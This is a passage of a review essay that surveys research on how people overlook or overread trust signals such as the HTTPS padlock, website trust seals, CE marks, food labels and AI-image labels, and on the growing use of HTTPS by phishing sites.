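Interviewers can ask people what they mean by "secure", and interviews have revealed an error that the surveys mostly missed. *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn’t Need 2FA* (Krombholz, Busse and colleagues, 2019) reports on interviews with 18 ordinary users and 12 system administrators, nearly all in Austria and Germany. Each person drew what happens when someone sends an encrypted message, shops over HTTPS and banks online, and talked through the drawing. The exercise was meant to bring out assumptions that people hold but can't state.

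Eight of the 18 ordinary users clearly underestimated what HTTPS does, and six had a realistic idea of it. Overreading was less common. Three users thought HTTPS could prevent phishing, and one thought it could keep out viruses. Nine did not know what to expect from a site with HTTPS, and some said they had never noticed the lock. One user thought the lock meant they had to log in and, because they were bad at remembering passwords, would click around to make it go away.

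The paper's title comes from a user who reasoned that banks ask for a second login step, such as a one-time code, because HTTPS is too weak. This confuses encryption with authentication, which establishes who is logging in. The confusion is widespread. When Herbert and colleagues asked people to rate the statement that online banking needs two login steps to encrypt the connection, the average rating in Germany was 4.10, even though Germans were the least inclined to believe the survey's misconceptions overall.

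Seven of the users and six of the administrators expressed distrust of HTTPS or of the lock. One administrator dismissed the lock as "pure marketing". Another participant said that the lock's purpose was to build trust and that it did not mean the website was secure. Krombholz and colleagues quote this remark as an example of underestimating HTTPS. But the participant was right that the lock does not mean a website is secure, and a survey about overreading might well have counted the answer as correct.

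Percentages from a sample of 30 can't be reliably applied to other people, but the sample does show that some people make the opposite error. A survey that counts only the extra protections people attribute to a padlock will miss anyone who doubts the one protection it does indicate. Correcting one error can also worsen the other. A blunt message that the padlock does not make a site safe might help the three users who expected protection from phishing, but also reinforce the doubts of the eight who already underestimated encryption.

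Eight ordinary users and two administrators said that phone apps were generally unencrypted and so not to be trusted, and one user did his banking only in the browser on his computer. Eight users and two administrators also named WhatsApp as a bad example, although it encrypts messages from end to end. Evidently, an app's presence in an official store had not convinced these people that it sent their data safely. The interviews were about encryption, so they do not show whether the same people assumed that the store had checked its apps for malware.

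Ruoti, Monson and colleagues (2017), in *Weighing Context and Trade-offs*, interviewed 23 people in suburban Washington state, most of them middle-aged parents. A majority understood the basic principle of encryption with a shared key, but misconceptions about the browser's lock and similar indicators still led to insecure behaviour, such as ignoring the browser's warnings about a faulty connection. Ruoti and colleagues advised against simply drawing more attention to the lock. Doing so could cause harm as long as people take the lock as a sign of general safety.

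Their participants also believed that no combination of technologies could make them perfectly safe, and weighed each precaution against the trouble it caused. Some people who see a lock think only that it probably helps a bit, and carry on because they want what the website offers rather than because they believe they are safe.

Interviews and surveys record what people say they believe, which may not affect what they do. In the Austrian and German interviews, 20 of the 30 participants never mentioned a security indicator while drawing. Misreading the padlock does no harm to someone who never looks at it, and someone who reads it correctly may still give her card number to a thief because the site looks right. Kelley and Bertenthal (2015), in *Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web*, set out to separate what users say about browser indicators from what they do, reasoning that most users are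 unaware of the indicators and that those who are aware of them sometimes ignore them.

### A seal that raised the wrong expectation

People's beliefs about what a trust seal means are easier to judge right or wrong than their beliefs about padlocks, because the seal's issuer usually publishes what it checked.

The American and Canadian institutes of accountants created the WebTrust seal for online shops in the late 1990s. Before a shop could display it, an accountant had to evaluate the shop's business practices and controls against published criteria and issue a clean report, but the seal gave no assurance about the goods.

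Accountants had reason to expect that shoppers would miss this distinction. Their profession had long worried about an "expectation gap" between what the public thinks an independent accountant is responsible for and what the accountant has agreed to do. Pacini and Sinason (1999), in *The Law and CPA WebTrust*, warned colleagues that many shoppers might take the seal as a guarantee of the quality of the goods, and that a disappointed customer might then sue the accountant.

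Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust SM Assurances*, gave 106 accounting students a case about a company selling over the internet and examined how the WebTrust seal affected their view of it. The seal raised the students' opinion of the company's products, which it did not cover, but did not increase their confidence in the business and security practices it did cover. Product quality was also the most important influence on whether the students were willing to buy from a site with the seal.

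The result is striking because the participants were training for the profession that issued the seal. Someone who has never heard of an audit is unlikely to do better. But the purchase was hypothetical, and with only 106 participants the study could have missed a modest effect of the seal on confidence in business practices. The students may also have assumed that any company in a written case kept proper records, in which case the seal would have added little to their confidence.

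A halo effect could explain the rise in perceived quality, since the students might have formed a better impression of the whole company. Conversational implicature could also explain it, since shoppers would most like a seal to certify the quality of the goods. Asking the students whether the company treated its staff well might have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

Pacini and Sinason recommended a warning, on the shop's site or in the accountant's report, that the accountant did not guarantee the quality of the goods, the prices or the delivery times. They also advised accountants to consider how the warning would affect sales of the service, because one that was too strong or too prominent might scare off both shops and their customers. Part of what a shop pays for may be the broader assurance that customers wrongly read into the seal, in which case an issuer that corrected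 the misreading would make its seal worth less.

The problem extended beyond accountants' seals. In *Signals of Trustworthiness in E-Commerce*, Kimery and McCord (2006) studied three better-known ones: TRUSTe's privacy seal, the Better Business Bureau's online reliability seal, and the seal of VeriSign, a company that sold website certificates. People were poor at recalling which seals they had seen on a shop's website, had limited familiarity with the programmes behind them, and had incomplete and largely inaccurate ideas of what each seal vouched for.

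Kimery and McCord inferred that such seals might fail to build trust, because shoppers either do not notice or do not understand them. Poor recall supports that view, although people can forget a badge that slightly reassured them at the time. Poor understanding is weaker support. Houston and Taylor's students also misunderstood their seal, but it still raised their opinion of the goods, so a shop may benefit more from a seal that customers misunderstand than from one they fully understand.

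### The CE mark

Researchers surveying people about the CE mark have to decide what counts as knowing its meaning: knowing what the letters stand for, what claim the law attaches to them, or whether anyone has checked that claim. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) addressed the last of these. It warned consumers that the mark, which manufacturers apply themselves, does not guarantee that a product is safe, healthy or environmentally friendly.

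According to NSAI, Ireland's standards body, 92% of people in a survey knew that CE stands for "Conformité Européenne". Someone can know this and still believe that an EU laboratory has tested the product. NSAI's own advice would not have corrected that belief. Its chief executive cautioned that counterfeiting and misuse of the mark meant there was never a complete guarantee of safety, but its tips for Christmas shoppers said that the mark means a product complies with all safety standards, when often the maker has only declared that it does.

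In April 2026, 1,560 UK adults rated their familiarity with a set of trust marks for Amtivo's *Britain's £5 Billion Trust Problem* (2026). About 12% had never seen the CE mark or its British counterpart, the UKCA mark, and 34% had seen one but did not know what it meant. The other 54% said they knew what it meant, though about half of them said it did not influence them. Amtivo is a certification company, so it stands to gain if people decide they need help telling good marks from bad ones.

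Amtivo's survey nevertheless included an unusually good check on how far to believe such answers. Amtivo had invented three of the thirteen marks, giving them plausible names and professional-looking logos. Almost a third of people (31.9%) thought they recognised at least one of the three, and 16.7% said they knew what at least one meant. The most successful was UKPAS, supposedly a plumbing scheme, which about 10% of people claimed to know, including nearly 4% who said they had found it useful or relied on it. Its name differs by one letter from UKAS, the UK body that accredits certifiers, which may have helped.

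Amtivo overstates people's understanding when it says that nearly everyone who has seen the best-known marks can say what they stand for. People only had to claim that they knew. In Carroll's survey, which asked people to explain the padlock, 63% thought they knew what it meant but only 7% were right. The 54% who claimed to know the CE or UKCA mark must therefore include some who did not.

Of the people who were very confident that they could spot a fake mark, 33.2% claimed to be familiar with one of the invented marks, compared with 9.9% of those who were not at all confident. Asking people whether they feel well informed about a mark is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it, and may even identify the wrong people as needing no help.

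It is uncertain how much any of this affects what people buy. In Amtivo's survey, 27% said they had found the CE or UKCA mark useful or had relied on it for an important decision. But UKFT's *How UK consumers use and interact with online marketplaces* (2026) reports that in a study of online marketplace use by the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards, only 13% said they actively looked for official safety marks, while 58% used reviews to check a product. The two figures need not conflict, since the first covers a lifetime of shopping and the second covers a habit on certain websites, where the mark may be too small to see in the photograph. Both depend on people's memory of their own behaviour, which their answers about the invented marks have shown to be unreliable.

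## Experiments on whether the signals change trust and behaviour

Experimenters can watch how people respond to an assurance signal instead of relying on what people remember. In one experiment, people typed their bank passwords into a page that had no padlock. In another, people trusted a fake bank partly because of a seal that anybody could copy. Both results can hold for the same population because a signal affects people only if they notice it and take it to mean something. Overreading is a mistake in interpreting a signal, so only people who notice the signal can make it.

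The average effect across all participants depends on both how many notice the signal and how those who notice it interpret it. Suppose a third of participants notice a padlock, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to enter a password. The rate for all participants then rises by only 5 points, which a small experiment will usually fail to detect. The average effect could therefore be weak even if a minority badly overread the signal.

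### Spotting fake sites

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, in *Why Phishing Works* (2006), showed 22 university students and staff a series of websites and asked them which were fake. Participants imagined that they had reached each site from a link in an email, and they could click around it. Nineteen sites counted towards the score: seven genuine ones, nine copies of real phishing pages and three fakes that the researchers had built. Participants knew that some of the sites were fake, so they were probably more careful than usual. They still judged only 11.6 of the 19 correctly on average, while random guessing would average 9.5.

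The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Twenty of the 22 participants thought it was genuine. The page itself contained a picture of a padlock and a VeriSign logo. Six people clicked the logo, which opened a real VeriSign page with accurate information about the certificate for the bank's real site, bankofthewest.com, not for the fake. Any site could link to that VeriSign page.

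Fifteen of the 22 participants said they never paid attention to the browser's own padlock, and seven said they looked at it occasionally. Ignorance was only part of the reason, since 11 of the 22 could explain that the padlock had to do with protecting data sent to or from the site. Some of those who did notice it gave more weight to a padlock inside the page, which anyone making a page can add, including a thief.

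The browser's padlock would have helped participants tell genuine sites from fakes. Dhamija and colleagues list an encrypted connection for four of the seven genuine sites and none of the fakes, so the padlock was fair evidence at the time that a site was genuine. Participants went by appearances instead. About three-quarters of them rejected a genuine, encrypted page from the broker Etrade, which had no graphics and used another company's web address. Half rejected a plain, encrypted login page from the bank Capital One.

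The five people who looked only at the contents of the page had the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9. People who also looked at the address did significantly better. The researchers reported no significant further gain among people who looked for the padlock as well, but they were comparing eight people with five, so only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

### Logging in without the padlock

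Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether people would notice if the padlock disappeared. They recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University, nearly all of them students, and asked each to do five small banking tasks on a laptop in an empty classroom. Some used their own accounts, while others played a doctor and used an account the researchers had set up.

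From the third task on, software on the laptop changed what people saw. It first removed the lock and "https" from the browser. Next, it also removed the picture each customer had chosen to recognise the bank's real site, and displayed an upgrade notice with "maintenance" misspelled. Finally, it replaced the login page with a full-page browser warning against continuing.

| What people saw | Entered the password, own account | Entered the password, playing a role |
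|---|---|---|
| No lock or "https" | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
| Chosen picture missing too | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped anyone whose behaviour they could not verify.

All the participants continued when the padlock disappeared, and none mentioned it when asked about difficulties with that task. This is strong evidence that people overlook a missing padlock, but weak evidence of how they interpret one that is present. Someone who believed that a padlock guaranteed an honest site would have behaved the same way if she had not noticed it was gone.

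The chosen picture may also have reassured people while the lock was missing. Banks had encouraged customers to rely on it, and Bank of America told them that confirming the picture was "how you'll know that it's safe to enter your Passcode". But an attacker who sat between the customer and the bank could fetch the right picture and display it, so the banks were teaching people to overread the signal. At least one participant did so. He explained that he had ignored the browser's warning and entered his password when he saw the proper picture.

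Although all 27 customers carried on, others might have refused. If one customer in ten would have refused, a sample of 27 would still contain no refusers about one time in 17.

### What role-play and the laboratory change

Schechter and colleagues also measured how much role-playing affects the results. Participants using their own accounts behaved more securely than the role-players as a whole, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.037). After the full-page warning, 36% of those using their own accounts entered their passwords, compared with 63% of the role-players. Experiments in which people risk somebody else's money therefore probably exaggerate their carelessness. Telling some role-players that their character worried about his password did not make them more careful.

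Even participants who used their real accounts could reasonably assume that nobody was trying to rob them, because they were in a Harvard classroom on laptops lent by the researchers. Three potential participants refused to sign the consent form because they did not want to expose their banking data, so the study lost some of the most cautious people. By contrast, asking people to look for fakes, as in the 2006 experiment, makes them more vigilant than they would be at home.

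### A phishing email with and without HTTPS

One way round these problems is to send people a fake phishing email at work without telling them they are in an experiment. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues, in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy* (2019), did this to 266 IT staff at an American university, with the approval of its ethics board. The email warned that the recipient's device might be compromised, and that the university would ban it from the campus network unless its owner logged in. The link led to illinois-abuse.com, which showed a copy of the university's login page. The researchers randomly assigned each person either an HTTPS version of the link and page or an unencrypted HTTP version. The fake page deleted any passwords before they left the browser.

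The counts below leave out people who seemed to be toying with the site, for example by entering impossible passwords.

| | HTTP | HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the email | 122 | 125 |
| Seen to open it | 75 | 65 |
| Visited the fake page | 45 | 47 |
| Entered a password | 25 | 32 |

Of the people recorded as opening the email, 60% visited the HTTP page and 72% visited the HTTPS page. Among visitors, 56% entered a password on the HTTP page and 68% on the HTTPS page. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 58.0%, but 32 of 47 is 68%.) Neither difference was statistically significant, and Ma and colleagues called their results merely suggestive.

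The difference in clicks is even weaker than it looks. Of everyone who was sent the email, 36.9% visited the HTTP page and 37.6% visited the HTTPS page. The gap appears only because the researchers recorded fewer openings in the HTTPS group. They could detect an opening only if the recipient's email program loaded a logo, and some programs do not. Comparing everyone who was sent the email is safer because the researchers randomised the emails they sent, not the ones people opened.

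On that basis, 20.5% of the HTTP group and 25.6% of the HTTPS group gave away a password. A 5-point gap would matter a great deal to a university with thousands of staff, but the groups were so small that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 5-point fall to a 16-point rise. An experiment would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The study therefore doesn't establish whether HTTPS makes phishing more effective, although people have sometimes taken it as proof that it does.

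It also reveals little about why people were fooled, because only ten victims completed a usable follow-up survey. Six said they had entered their passwords because the page looked legitimate, and only three of the ten mentioned the web address or the sender's email address at any point.

### How people can both overlook and overread a signal

Laboratory studies of browser padlocks seem to contradict one another. In a 2016 review of these studies, Felt and colleagues described an eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen in which most participants looked at the lock during common online tasks. Yet in a Harvard study, no participants reacted when the lock disappeared. Part of the explanation is that an absence is hard to notice. Looking at the lock also doesn't affect people's behaviour unless they have a doubt that they think the lock can resolve.

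The padlock probably matters most when people are unsure about a site. Someone logging in to the bank she has used for two years already trusts it. In the 2022 survey of Chrome users, people were judging an unfamiliar plant shop, and far fewer were willing to order when the padlock was missing. The studies differed in other ways too, since the plant shop was only a picture and the researchers had asked people to assess it. But doubt would explain how the same person could ignore the padlock at her bank for years and then take it as proof of honesty at an unfamiliar shop.

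If this is right, people are most likely to overread a signal when a mistake would harm them most. This is another reason to follow Ruoti and colleagues' advice against simply drawing more attention to the lock.

### Seals on ticket sites

*Security Education against Phishing* (Kirlappos and Sasse, 2012) tested how people buy from unknown sellers when real money is at stake. Thirty-six participants had five minutes to choose among six sites selling tickets for a music festival. Each started with £60 and could keep whatever was left after buying a ticket, but would get nothing extra if the site was fraudulent. All the sites were local copies of legitimate retailers. Half the participants also had a tool called Solid, which showed a green light for safe sites, yellow or grey for uncertain ones and red for dangerous ones.

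Afterwards, 13 of the 36 said that logos on the sites had affected their choice. The VeriSign logo was the most popular. Six people said they trusted it because they had seen it on other sites they trusted, but none of them could explain what it stood for. They were partly judging the logo by the sites that displayed it, which would be sound reasoning if fraudsters could not copy a logo.

Only two people tried clicking a logo or looked for a valid certificate behind it. Three others took the logos of Visa, MasterCard and similar firms as a sign that the site was real, and two were reassured by a site's claim that it gave a tenth of its profits to Oxfam.

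These are people's own explanations, and every participant saw the same logos, so the experiment cannot establish that a logo changed anyone's choice. The coloured lights are a better test because only half the participants had them. Ten of the 18 people with the lights chose a green site, compared with five of the 18 without them. Kirlappos and Sasse reported a significant shift (p = 0.03), but a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.09. The eight people who had the lights and still chose a yellow or grey site all said the cheaper tickets had tempted them. They had noticed the signal and decided to take the risk, so they neither overlooked nor overread it.

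Some evidence suggests that endorsement logos make fake pages more convincing. *Deceit and Deception*, a large user study of phishing, found that people rated pages with deceptive web addresses as more authentic when the pages carried third-party endorsement graphics. Encryption also appeared to have some effect, but much less than a web address that matched the page. Too much emphasis on security, however, made people more suspicious.

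Seals can also put people off. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why so skeptical?*, argue that earlier researchers found mostly benefits partly because they used well-known seals and introduced them favourably. In their online experiment with 757 participants, people became sceptical when a seal seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. Sceptical people were more likely to think the company was trying to manipulate them, trusted it less and felt less protected.

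The experiment measured opinions of a company, not purchases. Scepticism of this kind is also not the same as understanding what a seal covers. A sceptic may doubt that anyone checked the site at all, and so reject good information about its security as well as the unfounded belief that it will deliver what people order.

### Food labels and unrelated attributes

Experiments with food labels largely avoid the problem of participants not noticing the signal, because the researcher shows everyone the label. They also allow a cleaner test of whether trust spreads to an attribute that nobody checked. An organic label describes how a food was produced, which has no bearing on its calorie content.

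In one experiment, more than 100 participants saw nutrition information with identical calorie figures for ordinary Oreos and a similar cookie made with organic flour and sugar, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Misconceptions about Organic Foods' Calories Uncovered*. Schuldt and Schwarz (2010), in *The "organic" path to obesity?*, found that people still thought the organic cookies had fewer calories than the conventional ones and could be eaten more often.

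Organic food is more common in healthier categories, as the Danish supermarket study showed, so a shopper with no other information could sensibly guess that an organic snack had fewer calories. When the calorie count is printed on the packet, she has no reason to guess unless she did not read it. The result therefore looks like the strong form of the halo effect.

The effect was larger among people who cared more about the environment, even though they might be expected to know more about organic food. Similarly, Yu found that the label on milk had more influence on people who cared about protein. In a second experiment by Schuldt and Schwarz, participants were more forgiving of a person who wanted to lose weight but skipped exercise if that person had chosen organic food.

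Fair-trade labels are an even stricter test, because they concern how growers are treated and need not involve any change to the ingredients. The University of Michigan's *Consumers mistake fair-trade foods for lower-calorie* describes two further studies in which Schuldt, Schwarz and a French colleague found that ethical claims could also make food seem lower in calories. Largely the same team ran both sets of studies. The studies measured judgements, so they do not establish that people eat more as a result.

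The best-known evidence on eating is less dependable. In 2006 Brian Wansink and Pierre Chandon reported that "low fat" labels led people to eat more of a snack. Wansink later resigned from Cornell University after an investigation there found academic misconduct, including misreporting of data, and journals retracted several of his papers (Medical Xpress, 2018). The retraction described in that report concerned a different study, about cookbook recipes, and is not a finding against the 2006 paper. Even so, the 2006 result needs independent replication before it can support a claim about overreading.

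### What people infer from a missing label

A signal can also change how people see items that do not carry it. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues called one version of this the "implied truth effect". When fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, readers believed those headlines less but became more inclined to believe headlines without a warning, including false ones. Some readers apparently assumed that headlines without a warning had passed a check, when often nobody had checked them.

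*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) compares the sizes of the two effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings in Pennycook's first experiment lowered belief in the marked headlines by about 0.032 and raised belief in the unmarked ones by about 0.011. Larger, more noticeable warnings in a second experiment increased both effects, and the rise was still about a third the size of the fall.

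Pawelczyk and colleagues then looked for the same effect with AI-generated pictures. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics, and asked whether the event in each picture had really happened. Six pictures were real photographs and six were made or altered with AI tools. One group saw no labels. For each of the other participants, the researchers picked three of the six AI pictures at random and labelled them either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

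The labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth as much.

Some increase in trust in the unlabelled pictures was reasonable. Without labels, half the pictures were AI-made. When three of the fakes were labelled, only three of the nine unlabelled pictures were AI-made, so an unlabelled picture was more likely to be real. Participants did not know these proportions, but anyone who assumed that the labels caught some of the fakes and no real photographs should have trusted the rest a little more. It would be a mistake to assume that the labels caught every fake.

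The experiment did not establish that people believed unlabelled fakes more, which would be the worrying outcome. Belief in the unlabelled real photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant, while belief in the unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which was not. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, and the researchers warn that their sample was too small to settle the matter.

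Even if the rise of 0.011 for each unlabelled fake is real, the fall of 0.09 for each labelled one means that labels would do more good than harm as long as they reached more than about one fake in nine. The same calculation for Pennycook's first experiment gives about one in four, if the rise applied equally to false headlines. Both calculations assume that the rise stays the same when labels are rare, but it would probably shrink. Pawelczyk and colleagues nevertheless argue that even a small rise could do real damage across a whole platform.

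The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" reduced belief by almost the same amount, with no detectable difference between them, even though the first describes how a picture was made and the second describes what it may do to the viewer. The researchers suggest that people treat any such label as a general sign to be careful. However, the labels were more alike than they sound, because smaller text under both stated that the post contained AI-generated media. The AI pictures in this experiment also showed invented scenes, so people who read "AI-generated" as "this did not happen" were usually right, but they would be wrong about an AI picture of a real event.

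The question after each picture also encouraged participants to look closely. People scrolling through their own feeds would miss more of the labels, which should weaken both effects.

As a remedy, Pennycook and colleagues added a "Verified" mark to headlines that had passed a check. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, this removed the implied truth effect, presumably because readers no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed. However, the mark is itself a new assurance signal with a narrow scope, and a reader could take a mark on a headline to cover the whole article.

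## Measurements from the live web

In experiments, researchers decide who sees a signal, but on the live web, site owners decide whether to display one, and a browser maker can remove one for millions of people at once. Measurements of these events can show whether a signal deserved trust and whether people acted differently without it, but they show much less about what people thought the signal meant.

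### Who carried TRUSTe's seal

Under Edelman's condition, a signal is useful only if trustworthy sites have it more often than untrustworthy ones. Testing this requires an independent measure of trustworthiness, which Edelman took from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software typed a fresh email address into each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also used a separate virtual computer to install the programs a site offered and scan for spyware. Edelman matched SiteAdvisor's ratings to the member lists of TRUSTe and of BBBOnline, the Better Business Bureau's privacy seal, for about half a million of the web's most popular sites.

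| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Nearly 95% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal passed, so most people who relied on it came to no harm. But an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal, so a shopper who knew nothing else about a site should have become slightly more wary on seeing the seal.

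The opposite pattern for BBBOnline rests on three failing sites among its 287 members. About seven would have failed at the general rate, and chance alone would produce three or fewer roughly 7% of the time. Edelman's own tests also found no statistically significant difference. A real difference is plausible, though, because BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. BBBOnline's stricter checks were slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants.

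TRUSTe's members may have run more elaborate sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. The gap remained when Edelman adjusted for each site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. It was smaller but still statistically significant when he compared only sites that offered downloads or had email sign-up forms. His coefficients imply that roughly 7% of TRUSTe's members in this group were untrustworthy, compared with between 4% and 5% of the other sites, so members were about one and a half times as likely to fail, rather than twice.

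Edelman had also predicted that a seal still trusted for its early reputation would attract worse members over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating. The share with bad ratings was 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006, when there were 1,554 members. (These figures cover all members, not just popular sites, which is presumably why the last one is below 5.4%.) The trend fits the prediction, but Edelman had to apply current ratings to earlier years, so a founding member that had only recently started sending spam would count as bad from the start.

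### Spam, spyware and the promise of a privacy seal

SiteAdvisor's tests did not measure what either privacy seal promised, since neither TRUSTe nor BBBOnline had rules about the software a site offered or the amount of email it sent. TRUSTe required sites to disclose what information they collected and how they used it, and to take part in a complaints process. One member, maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partners' offers. A test address given to the site received 485 emails a week from many different senders, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses.

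Edelman acknowledged the mismatch but argued that SiteAdvisor measured the outcomes users care about, and that users seemed to treat seals as general signs of good business practice. He cited no survey for this, although Kimery and McCord's finding that people largely misunderstood what seals vouched for somewhat supports him. If he was right about users, the 5.4% is a measure of the harm that overreading can cause. The seal could have been accurate on all 50 bad sites and still have led people to spam and spyware.

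The figure is therefore weak evidence that TRUSTe broke its own promise. The case of Gratis Internet is stronger evidence. TRUSTe investigated complaints about this company in 2004 and cleared it, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold 7.2 million people's names and contact details in violation of its own privacy policy. The seal was supposed to cover this kind of misuse of personal data. Years later, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against TRUSTe itself.

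TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It also conceded that its own programme would err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy, while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way. TRUSTe did not mention that Edelman, as he had disclosed, sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a for-profit company with its own way of telling people which sites to trust. A replication using someone else's ratings would therefore be useful, though his counts are easy to check and several of the certified sites he cites are hard to defend.

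Edelman had named four bad sites on TRUSTe's list. TRUSTe answered that two had left the programme and that a database error had put a third on the list. The fourth, Webhancer, made tracking software that Edelman had often seen install itself without consent. TRUSTe let Webhancer keep its seal and said the company would have to submit the software to a new, separate programme, because software went beyond the requirements for websites. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that people who saw the seal in the meantime would wrongly conclude that TRUSTe had already reviewed Webhancer's products.

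The two sides largely agreed on what the Webhancer seal covered but disagreed about whether that was enough. A reader commented under TRUSTe's post that it had for years rejected complaints about members' software as outside its scope, yet he could find no description of that scope on its website. TRUSTe's defence had some merit, but it would have been much stronger if people who saw the seal could have found out what it didn't cover.

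### HTTPS on phishing sites

The padlock's value as evidence of honesty fell much further, although its meaning did not change. In the 2006 experiment by Dhamija and colleagues, none of the fake sites had an encrypted connection. Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* reports counts by PhishLabs, an anti-phishing company. About 5% of phishing sites used HTTPS in the third quarter of 2016, and 49% did two years later.

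The founder of PhishLabs, John LaCour, explained the rise in PhishLabs' *More Than Half of Phishing Sites Use HTTPS*. Attackers could easily create free domain-validated certificates, and the web as a whole was moving to HTTPS because browsers had begun to warn people about pages without it. By the end of 2019, according to PhishLabs' *Abuse of HTTPS on Nearly Three-Fourths of All Phishing Sites*, he was saying that virtually every website used encryption, good or bad. The share reached 82.7% in early 2021, as PhishLabs (2021) reported, and APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) notes that this was the first quarter without an increase. (APWG, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, is an industry association.)

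In the newest count, *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) scanned 33,387 reported phishing pages between April and August 2026, along with 34,115 ordinary pages for comparison. It retrieved certificate data for 95.4% of the phishing pages and 98.6% of the ordinary ones.

| Period | Share of phishing sites | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2016 | about 5% | Anderson |
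| Third quarter of 2017 | about 25% | Anderson |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 49% | Anderson |
| First quarter of 2019 | 58% | PhishLabs |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 74% | PhishLabs |
| First quarter of 2021 | 82.7% | PhishLabs |
| April to August 2026 | 95.4% | Çolhak and colleagues |

The last row is separate from PhishLabs' series. Çolhak and colleagues recorded whether they could retrieve a certificate from the server. An attempt can fail even when the server has one, so the true share could be higher. But a server with a certificate may still deliver a particular page without encryption.

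The share of phishing sites that use HTTPS also depends heavily on which sites are counted. In the quarter when PhishLabs found 82.7%, the Brazilian company Axur found only 56% among attacks in Brazil. Infosecurity Magazine's *Volume of HTTPS Phishing Sites Surges 56% Annually* (2023) reports that the software company OpenText counted 32% for 2021 and 49% for 2022. Recent figures are closer together. According to SecurityBrief UK, the security company Zscaler found that 95% of phishing was in encrypted traffic from October 2025 to March 2026, though Zscaler sells tools for inspecting such traffic and has a reason to stress the point.

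If the 2026 scans are roughly right, encryption is now almost worthless as evidence that a site is genuine. A certificate raises the odds of that by about 3%, although a missing certificate roughly triples the odds that the site is a phishing site.

Someone wondering about an unfamiliar shop would learn far more from its domain's registration date than from the padlock. Çolhak and colleagues excluded pages on free hosting services and looked up when the remaining domains were registered. About 21% of the phishing domains with a known date were no more than a week old, while 91.5% of the ordinary ones were over five years old. The comparison slightly overstates the value of age, because the ordinary sites came from a ranking based on links, and older sites have had longer to collect them.

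Many phishers may have adopted HTTPS without thinking about the padlock, although many people assume they did so to exploit trust in it. In the 2026 scans, 45% of the phishing pages were on free hosting services, which commonly encrypt every page they host. Phishers would also have needed certificates just to avoid the browser's warning. OpenText's report describes attackers as well aware of what people believe about the padlock, and some surely are. The counts show that the padlock stopped separating honest sites from dishonest ones, but not how many people it has fooled. The phishing experiment on university staff was too small to determine that.

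### Hiding the organisation's name

Extended validation certificates did not spread among phishers in the same way. In early 2021 PhishLabs found only 11 phishing sites with one, and APWG reports that all 11 were hacked legitimate sites. Each certificate would have named the right organisation while phishers used the site to steal from its customers.

Until 2019 Chrome displayed that name beside the web address. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and four colleagues (2019), all at Google, tested whether it made any difference to real users. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of people using its standard version, who saw only the padlock, while another 1% served as a comparison group. Each group included millions of copies of the browser. The study did not ask people to imagine a purchase, and they did not know that researchers were interested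 in security, except perhaps for a few who read a notice in a panel meant for web developers.

| On sites with an extended validation certificate | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits that ended with a closed tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Suggestions of a saved payment card that people accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
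| Site information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The data rule out a fall in form submissions of more than about 0.3 percentage points, and none of the laboratory studies were nearly that precise.

People opened the information panel about twelve times as often when the name was shown and could be clicked, but most of them then did nothing in it. Thompson and colleagues suggest that some clicked a large target by accident and others were curious about the name, but they could not distinguish the two. Those who were curious would have noticed the signal without letting it affect whether they gave their card details.

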